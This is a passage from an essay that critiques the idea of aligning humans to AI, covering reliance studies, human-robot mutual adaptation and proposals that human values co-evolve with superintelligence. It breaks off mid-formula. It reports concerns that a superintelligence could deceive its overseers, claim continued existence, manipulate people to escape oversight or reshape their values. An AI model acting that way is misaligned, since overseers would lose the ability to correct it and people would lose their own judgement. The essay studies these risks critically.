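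Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, but for only 57% of the reasoning traces, the working that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering. A different model had written the arguments afterwards, with access to DeepSeek R1's answers but not to how it reached them. Even a trace may not faithfully describe a model's computation, but the arguments weren't a record of it at all. People felt they understood a process that the arguments didn't describe, so asking users whether they understand an AI system is a poor way to find out whether they do.

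### Accurate about AI, or similar to AI

In their account of critical thinking, Shen and colleagues write that people need to "calibrate their mental models to be more aligned with AI". This makes sense if "aligned with AI" means accurate about AI, but it could also mean that people should come to think as the AI does, which is a different claim.

The surrounding text mostly supports the first interpretation, since the recalibration it describes means matching trust to a system's record. Shen and colleagues recommend this when an AI isn't aligned with humans, and it doesn't make the AI any better aligned.

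But in the same passage, people compare their mental model of the AI with "their own mental model" to judge whether it is behaving rationally and ethically. The second model is the person's own view of what is rational and ethical, which serves as the standard for judging the AI. If people adjusted that model to match the AI, the comparison would no longer reveal the AI's faults. The phrase about calibration doesn't specify which model should change, though the definitions that follow it suggest it is the model of the AI.

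Having an accurate mental model of an instrument is different from having beliefs that match its readings. If a kitchen thermometer reads three degrees too high, a cook with an accurate model of it subtracts three degrees, while a cook who believes the reading thinks the meat is three degrees hotter than it is. The more faulty an instrument is, the more often someone who understands it will disagree with its readings.

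Accurate beliefs about an AI can lead a person to agree with it. If a system has been right about protein structures 99 times in 100, a biologist who knows this should usually believe its next prediction. But her reason is that its predictions match real proteins, and she should stop believing them if they no longer do.

Values differ from beliefs in this respect, because knowing what a system favours is no reason to favour it. A user may learn that a chatbot's career advice consistently ranks salary above time with family. She can then predict its recommendations and discount them, or look for advice elsewhere. Similarly, a union negotiator needs to understand accurately what the employer wants, but she would do her job badly if she came to want the same things.

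Understanding the chatbot and agreeing with it can be harder to separate in practice. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* notes that people developing a mental model imagine doing the work as if they were the system. Someone who does this with the chatbot has to reason temporarily as though salary mattered most. She can drop that assumption afterwards, but a study that recorded only whether she agreed with the chatbot couldn't show whether she had. Researchers would need to ask her both what the chatbot would recommend and what she would recommend. If she has understood the chatbot, her first answer will match its advice, whatever her second answer is.

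## Critically evaluating outputs: judging the AI by a human standard

A person who can predict what an AI system will recommend still has to decide what to do with the recommendation. Suppose a charity worker asks a chatbot to turn her notes into a report for donors. The draft lists 14,000 meals served, but her records show 11,400, so she corrects the figure. The draft also leaves out the families the charity turned away. This omission isn't a factual error, but she thinks donors ought to know about those families, so she adds them. She deletes a boastful closing paragraph and accepts the rest.

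She has compared the draft with the evidence and with her own aims. Her records were enough to catch the wrong figure, but the omission was a fault only because of what she wanted the report to do.

### Why the phrase points the wrong way

Shen and colleagues sensibly want people to think critically "instead of relying on AI blindly". But calling this "aligning humans to AI" gets the relation backwards, as it did with the hiring manager who overruled a ranking. The charity worker's records and aims are the standard the draft has to meet.

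Likewise, when a system fails an audit, it is the system that needs fixing, just as when it fails a bias test required by law.

A defender of the phrase could reply that people have to learn to check AI outputs, and may need to keep practising. When someone who used to accept whatever a chatbot wrote starts checking it, the change is in the person rather than the chatbot. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that people who habitually leave judgement to AI risk losing the ability to evaluate claims and sources. It concludes that controlling the AI from outside can't achieve alignment, which has to come from designing how the person and the AI work together.

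The reply is right that something in the person changes. Part of what she learns is about AI, such as that chatbots sometimes invent references, and that part belongs to the first reading, understanding. But much of the skill is knowing her subject, checking sources and being clear about what she wants, all of which she would also need to check a human colleague's draft. She has acquired the skill when she accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones, however often she disagrees with the AI. The risk of losing the skill is a good reason to protect it, but it doesn't make the AI the standard.

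### Four outcomes

When an AI gives advice that is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output.

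*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, quotes a stricter definition from Schemmer and colleagues, under which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system isn't relying on it appropriately, even though she will usually be right. An employee who spots a bad recommendation but follows it because her manager dislikes overrides doesn't meet the definition either.

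### More agreement, worse evaluation

Suppose three clerks each check the same 100 invoices. An AI labels each invoice as a duplicate or not, and it is right on 80. Because there are only two possible answers, a clerk who rejects a wrong one gives the right one.

Tom accepts all 100 answers. Ruth checks the invoices, accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Colin can't tell which answers are wrong but feels he ought to reject some, so he accepts 82 at random.

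| | Tom | Ruth | Colin (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 76 | 65.6 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 0 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Final score | 80 | 90 | 69.2 |

Tom agrees with the AI more often than Ruth does but scores 10 points lower. If "aligning humans to AI" meant getting people to agree with it, Tom would be the success, even though he evaluated nothing. Ruth and Colin agree with the AI equally often, but their scores are about 21 points apart.

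Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relationship. If someone accepts a share *a* of the answers without being able to tell right from wrong, and the AI is right on a share *p*, her expected accuracy is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

For Colin, that is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 69.2%. This figure rises with *a* as long as the AI does better than chance, so Colin could gain almost 11 points by copying Tom without getting any better at spotting wrong answers. Final accuracy alone is therefore also a poor measure of how well people evaluate AI. To see whether Colin has learned anything, his employer would have to count separately the right answers he accepts and the wrong ones he rejects.

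Counting total acceptances can mislead in another way. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of answers than the AI gets right. Ruth accepts 82 answers when the AI is right on 80, so by this measure she over-relies slightly. But she makes ten mistakes, accepting six wrong answers and rejecting four right ones, and these mostly cancel out in the total.

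As AI gets more accurate, a person has less room to improve on it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI's accuracy is *p*, someone who accepts less than a share 2*p* − 1 of its answers is certain to do worse than the AI alone. That threshold is 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 98% for one that is right 99% of the time, so rejecting even 3% of the second AI's answers guarantees a worse result.

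None of these counts shows why someone accepted an answer. Ruth might have reached the same conclusion without the AI. To deal with this, most researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. It lets researchers look at the two situations where the advice makes a difference, when only the AI is right and when only the person's first answer is right. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody asks for one.

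### What people do with advice that is sometimes wrong

Employers often keep a person in charge of an AI system in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Those experiments used older AI systems, but people can still make a newer system's results worse.

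In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 cars, with photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's advice. Three car experts had independently decided the right answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

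Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, an explanation, or all three.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
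| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Every group scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting all the advice. They could somewhat tell right advice from wrong, since overall they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and only 28% of the right advice. But there was three times as much right advice as wrong, so they rejected more than two right answers for every wrong one.

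The people who saw the most information scored 5 points higher than those who saw the least, but mainly because they agreed more, like Colin copying Tom. They accepted more of the wrong advice as well as more of the right advice. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice was about 13 points, compared with 12 for people who saw only the verdict. A company testing the display might well call the higher score an improvement in oversight.

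It is less certain how much the extra information weakened people's checking. Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four groups in how much wrong advice they rejected. When they pooled the groups, people who saw separate verdicts rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for people who didn't, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04).

The separate verdicts made people more accepting only when the two agreed. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right. Relying on agreement was understandable, because two assessments that agree are often more reliable in ordinary life. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports something similar in question-answering teams that could consult two AIs. When a team started with the right answer, the AIs misled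 it only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

In that study, teams relied on AI too little more often than too much, missing 3.9% of their opportunities for help. A general warning to trust AI less could therefore have made them perform worse. They needed better clues about which answers to trust. Coherent reasoning was a sign that an answer was correct, but people relied more on surface features such as quotations.

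Some interface changes seem to help. Raees and Papangelis list several with positive results, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice. However, Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports earlier findings that showing sources can help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, and that questions prompting them to reason can help them spot flawed claims. It also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, so a developer who goes by user satisfaction may remove the features that help most.

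Nearly all of this evidence comes from novices. Only two of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed involved people with expertise in the task or in AI. Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded car dealers, and an experienced dealer might have caught many more of GPT-5.1's mistakes.

### Does knowing about AI improve judgement?

People who evaluate AI also need some idea of how well they are doing it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem.

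They got 12.98 right on average but thought they got 16.50. People who took the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT probably helped. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than people using it. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 out of 100. This differs from the calibration gap because they were judging their joint performance with the AI, not the AI's accuracy. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people money for judging themselves accurately and found the same pattern.

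The scores are out of date because *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a model that answered every question on a full LSAT correctly. Someone who copied its answers would have no mistakes to catch but would be no better at evaluating AI.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. This is weak evidence that AI literacy makes people overconfident, because the correlation was small (0.21) and participants rated their own literacy in a questionnaire. Someone who overrates her logic may well overrate her knowledge of AI. Overestimation did not correlate significantly with self-rated ability to appraise AI critically. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says only that AI literacy can be very technical without helping people work well with AI.

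*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy workshop improved how students monitored and controlled their use of a language model in a science task. The students' ratings of their own knowledge barely changed, and those ratings didn't predict how they behaved or how well they did. So training can help, but a questionnaire about AI literacy may miss the improvement, and people who can't evaluate an output may still score well on it.

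### When there is no answer key

Researchers can sort people's decisions about invoices and logic problems into four outcomes because those tasks have right answers, but the charity worker's decision about the missing families has no right answer to check against. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) studied cases closer to hers. Twelve researchers from different disciplines kept diaries of moments when a language model they used as a research assistant didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed what had been at stake and how they would like to respond.

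Many entries recorded plain errors, such as invented authors and broken links. Others were harder to mark as right or wrong. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and got material mostly about the United States. Another was planning research on a sensitive topic and asked how to safeguard people taking part who were in distress. The assistant suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would keep the study from reflecting lived experience. The participant saw this as ethically problematic, and care for vulnerable people was among the values their group wanted to protect.

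In response, people rewrote prompts, supplied articles and named authors, or started a new chat. Some did nothing. When they imagined better tools, they asked for a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on, and sliders for trading one value against another. Several groups also wanted refusing to use the model to count as a legitimate response. In each case they kept their own values as the standard and changed either the output or their use of the system.

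One could extend the four outcomes to such cases by replacing "right" with "acceptable by the person's own values". A researcher who took the advice about people in crisis, against her own commitment to their care, would then be over-relying on the assistant. But only she could say which advice her values allow, and she might find that hard. Arzberger and colleagues report that participants often struggled to connect an awkward exchange with the value behind it. Counting how often she went along with the assistant wouldn't help, since agreement doesn't measure shared values any better than it measures accuracy.

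The study shows that some people notice value conflicts with an AI and act on them, but not how often people miss them. The researchers recruited a few participants through their personal networks and told them to look for problems. The participants' ideas for new tools are also untested, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that such tools would be an empty gesture unless the system acts on what users tell it.

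Arzberger and colleagues also worry about who does the work. One participant knew no tricks for writing prompts and didn't want to learn any. Another spent longer prompting the model for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it. They conclude that this kind of involvement should be optional, and that developers remain responsible for the faults in their systems. Evaluation takes time as well as skill, so a charity worker with forty reports due on Friday will probably accept drafts she would otherwise have corrected.

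## Adjusting behaviour: learning to work with AI and being made to fit it

People who use AI often change their behaviour, but not always for the same reason. Suppose three people change how they speak to a machine. Maria learns to say "comma" and "new paragraph" when she dictates letters because she wants them punctuated. Ken slows down for his car's voice control while the software adjusts to his accent, and after a month both have adapted somewhat. Ewan, who is from Glasgow, phones his bank, but its automated line can't understand him, so he has to put on an English accent to find out his balance.

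Shen and colleagues include "behavioral" adaptation in aligning humans with AI, and the term covers all three people. Maria has learned a skill, Ken and his car have adapted to each other, and Ewan is compensating for a fault in the bank's system. A recording would show only three people speaking with unusual care, so telling the cases apart would require knowing what each person was trying to do and whether the machine could have changed instead.

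Maria's case is the simplest. The result is judged against the letter she wants to send, and she would stop saying "comma" if an update made it unnecessary. She has aligned herself to the software only as a cellist aligns herself to a cello. The other two cases need more care. Robotics researchers were studying both years before anyone proposed bidirectional alignment.

### Robots that estimate how readily people give way

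Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a person and a robot as two players who each receive a reward that depends on what both of them do. In the simplest arrangement, the robot's reward is the person's:

R(robot) = R(human)

The robot then has to learn what the person wants and help with it. But when the robot has information that the person lacks, Nikolaidis and colleagues give it a reward of its own and let it guide the person towards what the researchers consider a better way of doing the task.

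Their main example is a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. HERB's sensor points forwards, so the job goes better if HERB faces the door. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the simple model of its partner that HERB uses for this task. When the two disagree, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α, called her adaptability, and otherwise continues her own way. HERB has to estimate α, and starts by treating five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Each time she sticks to her own way, HERB multiplies the weight on each value by 1 − α, the chance that someone with that adaptability would have refused.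 Ignoring a small allowance for random behaviour, one refusal lowers the average to 0.25 and a second lowers it to about 0.17. Once the estimate is low enough, HERB does the task her way. If she switches, the estimate rises and HERB keeps turning the table its own way.

In mutual adaptation, a person and an AI system each change their behaviour in response to the other. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested it on 69 people, who watched videos of the robot HERB and clicked buttons to turn a table. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), another 51 people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Both experiments compared the mutually adaptive robot with one that followed the person's preference and one that never changed its strategy.

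| What the robot did | Table: people who ended up doing it the robot's way | Bottles: people who switched to the robot's choice at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the person's preference | 26% | 2 of 17 |
| Adapted to how readily the person gave way | 57% | 12 of 16 |
| Never changed course | 100% | The arm went to its own choice regardless |

In both experiments, people trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the one that never changed its approach. In the bottle experiment, they trusted it about as much as the one that did what they wanted. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that mutual adaptation improves the team's performance while keeping people's trust.

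The claim about performance depends on who sets the target. In the bottle experiment, participants first said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up. The researchers then made the other bottle "optimal", worth 11 points instead of 10. They meant this to represent a case where, say, the first bottle was too heavy for the arm, but the bottles stood symmetrically on the table and neither was really a better choice. The higher team score therefore measures how often people gave up what they had asked for.

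The robot also gives in to a stubborn partner to keep her trust, but its calculation doesn't include the possibility that she is right. It steers an easygoing partner more. With the table, there was at least a good reason to switch, and HERB could have told people about its sensor. Someone who turned the table because she knew the robot needed to see the door would have been pursuing her own aim of getting the table out of the room, though she might have made exactly the same movements as someone who turned it because HERB wouldn't switch.

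### When only the person can change

The version of HERB that never changed course is a documented example of Ewan's problem. Everyone who worked with it ended up turning the table its way, because they couldn't finish otherwise. A fifth of them criticised its behaviour, and one called it "poorly designed".

HERB was deliberately made stubborn for the experiment, but *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a robot with a real limitation. A person and a robot clear a table together. The robot puts bottles in a red bin, but it doesn't know where a green bin is, and nobody tells the person this. If the robot reaches for the nearest bottle while the green bin is in the way, it can push a blue bin off the table, along with any cups the person has put in it. The person has to work out what the robot can't detect and move a bin before the robot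 reaches.

Moving the bin is sensible, since she wants the table cleared without cups ending up on the floor. But the robot is no better aligned with her than before. She has taken on extra work because of its fault, and if she gets good at this, the fault may become harder to notice. An engineer who looked only at the number of objects cleared might conclude that the robot needed no further work.

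The researchers didn't assume that everyone would learn, and they expected a robot to do better if it allowed for people adapting only partly. Nikolaidis and colleagues add in their 2017 overview that such a robot may fail on purpose to teach its partner. The deliberate failure could save trouble later, though telling people about the green bin would be quicker.

Participants in these experiments could leave, and those in the table study had only 50 cents at stake. Leaving a bank or an employer is harder, so people may put up with much more adjustment before they complain.

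### Conventions that only one pair understands

Sometimes it matters very little who adjusts to whom. Two people approaching each other in a corridor can pass on either side, as long as both choose left or both choose right. A choice that works because everyone involved makes it is called a convention.

AI systems that train together are very good at forming conventions, but other partners may not be able to follow those conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed this with a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves played very well together but significantly worse with a model of human play. The same pattern appeared in tests with real people, though it was weaker.

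In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of the game with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. The players can't discuss which recipe to make. Agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs. These new pairs often failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad, which suggests that the agents had come to rely on arbitrary signals.

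To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues train agents in stages. They begin with agents that follow fixed strategies, then train a second group to adapt to them. They freeze the second group and use it to train a third agent, which will play with people. Because the third agent's partners adapt within a game but have stopped learning, it can't develop a private code with them. In a test with 25 people, this agent and its human partner delivered 79.6% of their dishes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest competing method. Its results also improved over successive games with the same person.

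The agent had mostly learned to go first. With simulated partners, it usually committed to a recipe before they did, and they followed its lead in 84% of those games. This is harmless when any salad will do, but a person who can't stand tomatoes needs a partner that sometimes waits. Biswas and colleagues plan to study people with private preferences about the outcome, but this experiment didn't include any.

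Language is a harder test because people already have their own language habits. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures for their partner to identify. Each figure appeared five times.

| Pair | Correct, first time round | Correct, by the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
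| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% |

Two people soon settled on a short name such as "the ice skater", and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. The copies of GPT-5 wrote detailed descriptions of the figures and were still using 56 words at the end. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, its successful descriptions were not significantly more likely than failed ones to influence its next description. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

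Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons. Its messages became as short as people's, but copying the style of human conversation wasn't enough to produce shared names. Mixed pairs improved slightly but were still less accurate than pairs of people.

Newer models may not have closed this gap. In November 2026, *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* compared people with AI players, including GPT-6, in a cooperative game where a player can go wrong by acting too early. Only people's success rate rose consistently with all five types of partner, although the improvement was at least marginally significant with only two of them. If people are more adaptable than AI, a person and an AI can learn to work well together mainly because the person adjusts. This might be true of Ken and his car, but someone would need to check how much the software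 had changed.

### Who adapts in published research

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, checked who adapted in 50 works on people and AI working together. In 23 of them, neither side adapted, because the study covered a single encounter. Of the other 27, only the AI adapted in 8, only people in 12, and both in 7.

In the 12 works where only people adapted, adapting doesn't always mean learning a useful skill. Some cover the mental models people form, and others cover gains that depend on how expert someone already is. One found that repeated exposure to AI advice can wear away the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful alongside the AI, which also counts as adapting to AI, though nobody would aim for it.

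Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so 7 out of 50 is not an estimate of how common mutual adaptation is. An earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), reports two-way adaptation in 84% of its papers, but this much higher figure mostly reflects the review's selection criteria. It set out to collect papers on two-way adaptation and excluded those where only the machine adapted.

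A more serious gap is that only 11 of the 50 works followed people beyond one episode. A lasting change in how someone works, or the loss of a skill, may take months to appear.

Kumar and colleagues also found that researchers use terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently. One careful definition, in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, requires that "at least two parties change their behavior and/or mental models concurrently" while collaborating, in response to changes in the task or team. It draws on an older definition of team adaptation but drops the requirement that the change lead to a functional outcome for the whole team. A person and a robot could therefore meet the newer definition even if the changes they made left them worse at carrying tables together.

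### BiCA and a budget for human change

Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), a model from 2025, builds mutual adaptation into training. It has one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the AI and another for the "human". The two navigate a grid together and share a reward for doing it well. They communicate in a code that develops during training. Other networks translate between the two sides' internal representations and provide instruction.

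BiCA also limits how far each policy can move from its starting point. It measures the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Developers often use the same measure to stop a language model drifting too far from its original behaviour during training. For a change from old probabilities to new ones, it is

D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) × ln(new(x) / old(x))

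where the sum runs over the available options. Suppose someone turns left and right equally often at a junction, and after using a navigation app she turns left 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. No change would score zero. The measure isn't symmetrical, and going from 90/10 back to 50/50 scores 0.51 nats.

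Each policy has a budget, and training adjusts a penalty weight λ according to whether the policy has exceeded it:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (divergence − budget))

With a budget of 0.2 nats, a shift of 0.37 would still be possible, but it would raise the penalty and so discourage further change. If the shift later fell below 0.2, the penalty would decrease again.

BiCA succeeded in 85.5% of its navigation tests, compared with 70.3% for a one-way system. The "human" in these tests was a neural network that learned alongside the AI, as BiCA's developers acknowledge, so the result can't support their conclusion that alignment should run in both directions. Biswas and colleagues' jointly trained agents learned in the same way, and they usually failed with new partners. BiCA's developers count it as a strength that the agents developed their own code, which outperformed codes designed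 by people, but a new partner would struggle with a code that only those agents share. Pairs of GPT-5 copies did far better than GPT-5 paired with a person, which is another reason not to assume that success with a simulated partner predicts success with a real one.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the 15-point difference came from letting the "human" adapt, because the one-way system lacked several of BiCA's components at once. BiCA also scored 89.6% on a measure of mutual adaptation, against 27.2% for the one-way system, but a system built for one-way adaptation was bound to score badly on that measure. BiCA's 85.5% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the developers' tests of 15 BiCA variants in what they describe as the same environment, where none succeeded more than 16% of the time.

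Even a perfect result wouldn't settle whether people should accept the arrangement. The simulated human shared the AI's reward, so it had no aims of its own that the change could frustrate. Real people have such aims, and KL divergence doesn't take them into account. Suppose a woman with diabetes chooses fruit over cake half the time, and an app helps her raise this to 90%. Her behaviour has moved 0.37 nats, the same amount as if the app had pushed her to choose cake 90% of the time.

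A tight budget could even block the changes people want most. Someone who smokes after 95% of his meals and then stops completely, perhaps after years of trying, has moved 3 nats, about eight times as far as the woman who switched to fruit. A limit could still be a useful precaution, since slower changes give people more time to notice and object. But staying within the limit doesn't show that people were asked about the change or agreed to it. BiCA's developers say that how far AI should influence human thinking needs wider discussion.

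### Whose ends the change serves

A change in a person's behaviour counts as alignment when her own goals stay fixed and the change serves those goals, even after counting the effort it takes. It is only compliance when success is measured solely by whether she does what the system requires. Maria's spoken commas count as alignment, and so does turning the table HERB's way, for someone who wants it out of the room and knows about the sensor. The participants who gave up their chosen bottle for no real benefit were complying, even if they were happy to. The hiring manager was also complying once her adverts stopped asking for the patience she still valued.

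Ewan's case is harder to classify. Putting on an accent got him his balance, so in a narrow sense it served his ends. But he would also like to use the phone without faking an accent, and the bank could have made that possible by improving its software. Whether a change serves someone depends on the alternatives, and a system's owner usually has more control over those than its users do. Maria might also have preferred software that punctuated for her, so her case differs from Ewan's partly in degree. Saying "comma" takes her very little effort, and she can always type.

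An app can serve someone's ends without her agreement. It could steer the woman with diabetes towards fruit without telling her. Her blood sugar would improve, but she might still be angry when she found out, because she also wanted to make her own decisions. If the app asked her first, it could produce the same 0.37 nats without that objection.

Companies can learn something about whether people comply willingly by giving them another way to get the job done. If the bank opened a line with human staff and Ewan switched to it the next day, the accent he had put on for the automated line would be poor evidence that he had adapted happily. The bank's count of completed calls would not have shown this, because the bank recorded every call he made in that accent as a success.

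## Proposals that human values should change along with AI

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that human values "themselves need to be adaptable to change" to keep pace with AI systems that continually improve themselves. The 2024 review that set out bidirectional alignment doesn't ask anyone to change their values.

### Super Co-alignment

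Zeng and 15 colleagues, most of them at institutes and universities in Beijing, focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Existing alignment methods rely on people or weaker AI systems to judge a stronger system's work. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be able to deceive such judges or refuse to learn from them, so they want it to have good values of its own.

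But they see no reason why a superintelligence would keep conventional human values. They expect it to try to improve on those values and to ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. People would then have to change as well, so that both sides could live by values they had designed together. A superintelligence that had helped design these values would, they think, have good reason to live in harmony with people, though they admit there is no guarantee. In slides titled *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng calls aligning AI with humans "relatively easy" compared with aligning humans with the future, because human minds change more slowly than AI.

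Zeng and colleagues' roadmap begins with changes to the AI. Automated tools would find and correct any of its values that differ from people's, within safeguards that change as the AI develops. Developers would also try to give it a sense of self, an understanding of other minds, and empathy, so that it cared about the harm it might do. Zeng and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child, and want it done while people can still control the AI.

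Under one proposal, people and AI would work out shared values once AI reaches roughly human-level general intelligence. The draft principles for humans include empathy, respect for life and respect for an AI's privacy, while those for AI include safety and altruism. Both sides would commit to mutual trust. The principles are presented as an initial design for generations of people and AI to revise.

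Much of this would require little change in human values, since most people already value empathy and respect for life. Even respecting an AI's privacy might not require a new value, because someone who thinks it wrong to harm any being with interests of its own would only have to learn that an AI was such a being.

### Can people keep the final decision?

Zeng and colleagues also say that oversight should rest on a "human-centered ultimate decision". Whether this is compatible with changing human values depends on what the decision is meant to protect.

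A veto over an AI's plans protects people's values only if the AI isn't also changing those values. Suppose a town uses an AI planner but keeps a veto. The planner proposes building on the old cemetery, and the council refuses because residents want the graves left alone. Over the next ten years, residents talk to the planner about many things and gradually come to see their attachment to the graves as sentimental. When the planner proposes the same scheme again, the council approves it. People made both decisions, but the planner had influenced the values behind the second one.

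Zeng and colleagues reserve the joint design of values for AI that has reached human-level general intelligence, so one defence is that oversight comes first and shared values later. But people would be least able to tell good arguments from manipulation at that later stage. Zeng and colleagues warn that an AI that understands other minds could use "persuasive manipulation" to escape oversight. They also want the oversight system to correct humans' "strategic and inductive biases", which means it would correct the people who make the final decision.

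Zeng and colleagues don't say whether people could reject the shared values and keep their old ones. If so, "need to be adaptable" is only advice and is compatible with people making the final decision. But people wouldn't have the final decision if they had to change their values whatever they decided.

It is also unclear why human values would need to change. If developers succeed in giving an AI empathy, it will already care about what people value. If they fail, it may abandon the shared values when it no longer needs human cooperation. The proposal makes most sense for an AI that is well-meaning but has fair claims of its own. Even then, people could compromise without changing their values, as neighbours with different tastes in music do when they agree on quiet hours.

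### The case for letting values change

A better reason not to treat today's values as final is that people's values have long changed with the way they live. Research by Ronald Inglehart suggests that people who grow up with scarcity tend to put more weight on security and conformity, while those who grow up with stability put more on autonomy and self-expression. A technology that made people much richer or poorer could therefore change their values without anyone discussing them.

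Some of these changes were moral progress. Societies that once accepted slavery came to see it as abhorrent, and few people today would want a machine to have preserved the earlier view. Present values may include mistakes that will be just as obvious to later generations, and an AI that held people to those values would preserve the mistakes.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that harmful institutions survive partly because people's values and expectations support them, which is why reforms imposed from above often fail. An AI could strengthen that support just by satisfying people's existing preferences, for example by giving them more respectable ways to justify favouring their own group.

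### A simulation of assistants that slow people down

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, tried to estimate how large this effect could be. The three Google DeepMind researchers simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and usually ran the simulation for 10,000 steps. They represented each person's values as 60 numbers, 40 for broad values and 20 for local ones. They assumed that each person had a set of values that would serve them best in current conditions, and that this set changed over time.

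Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it at every step:

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × user's current values

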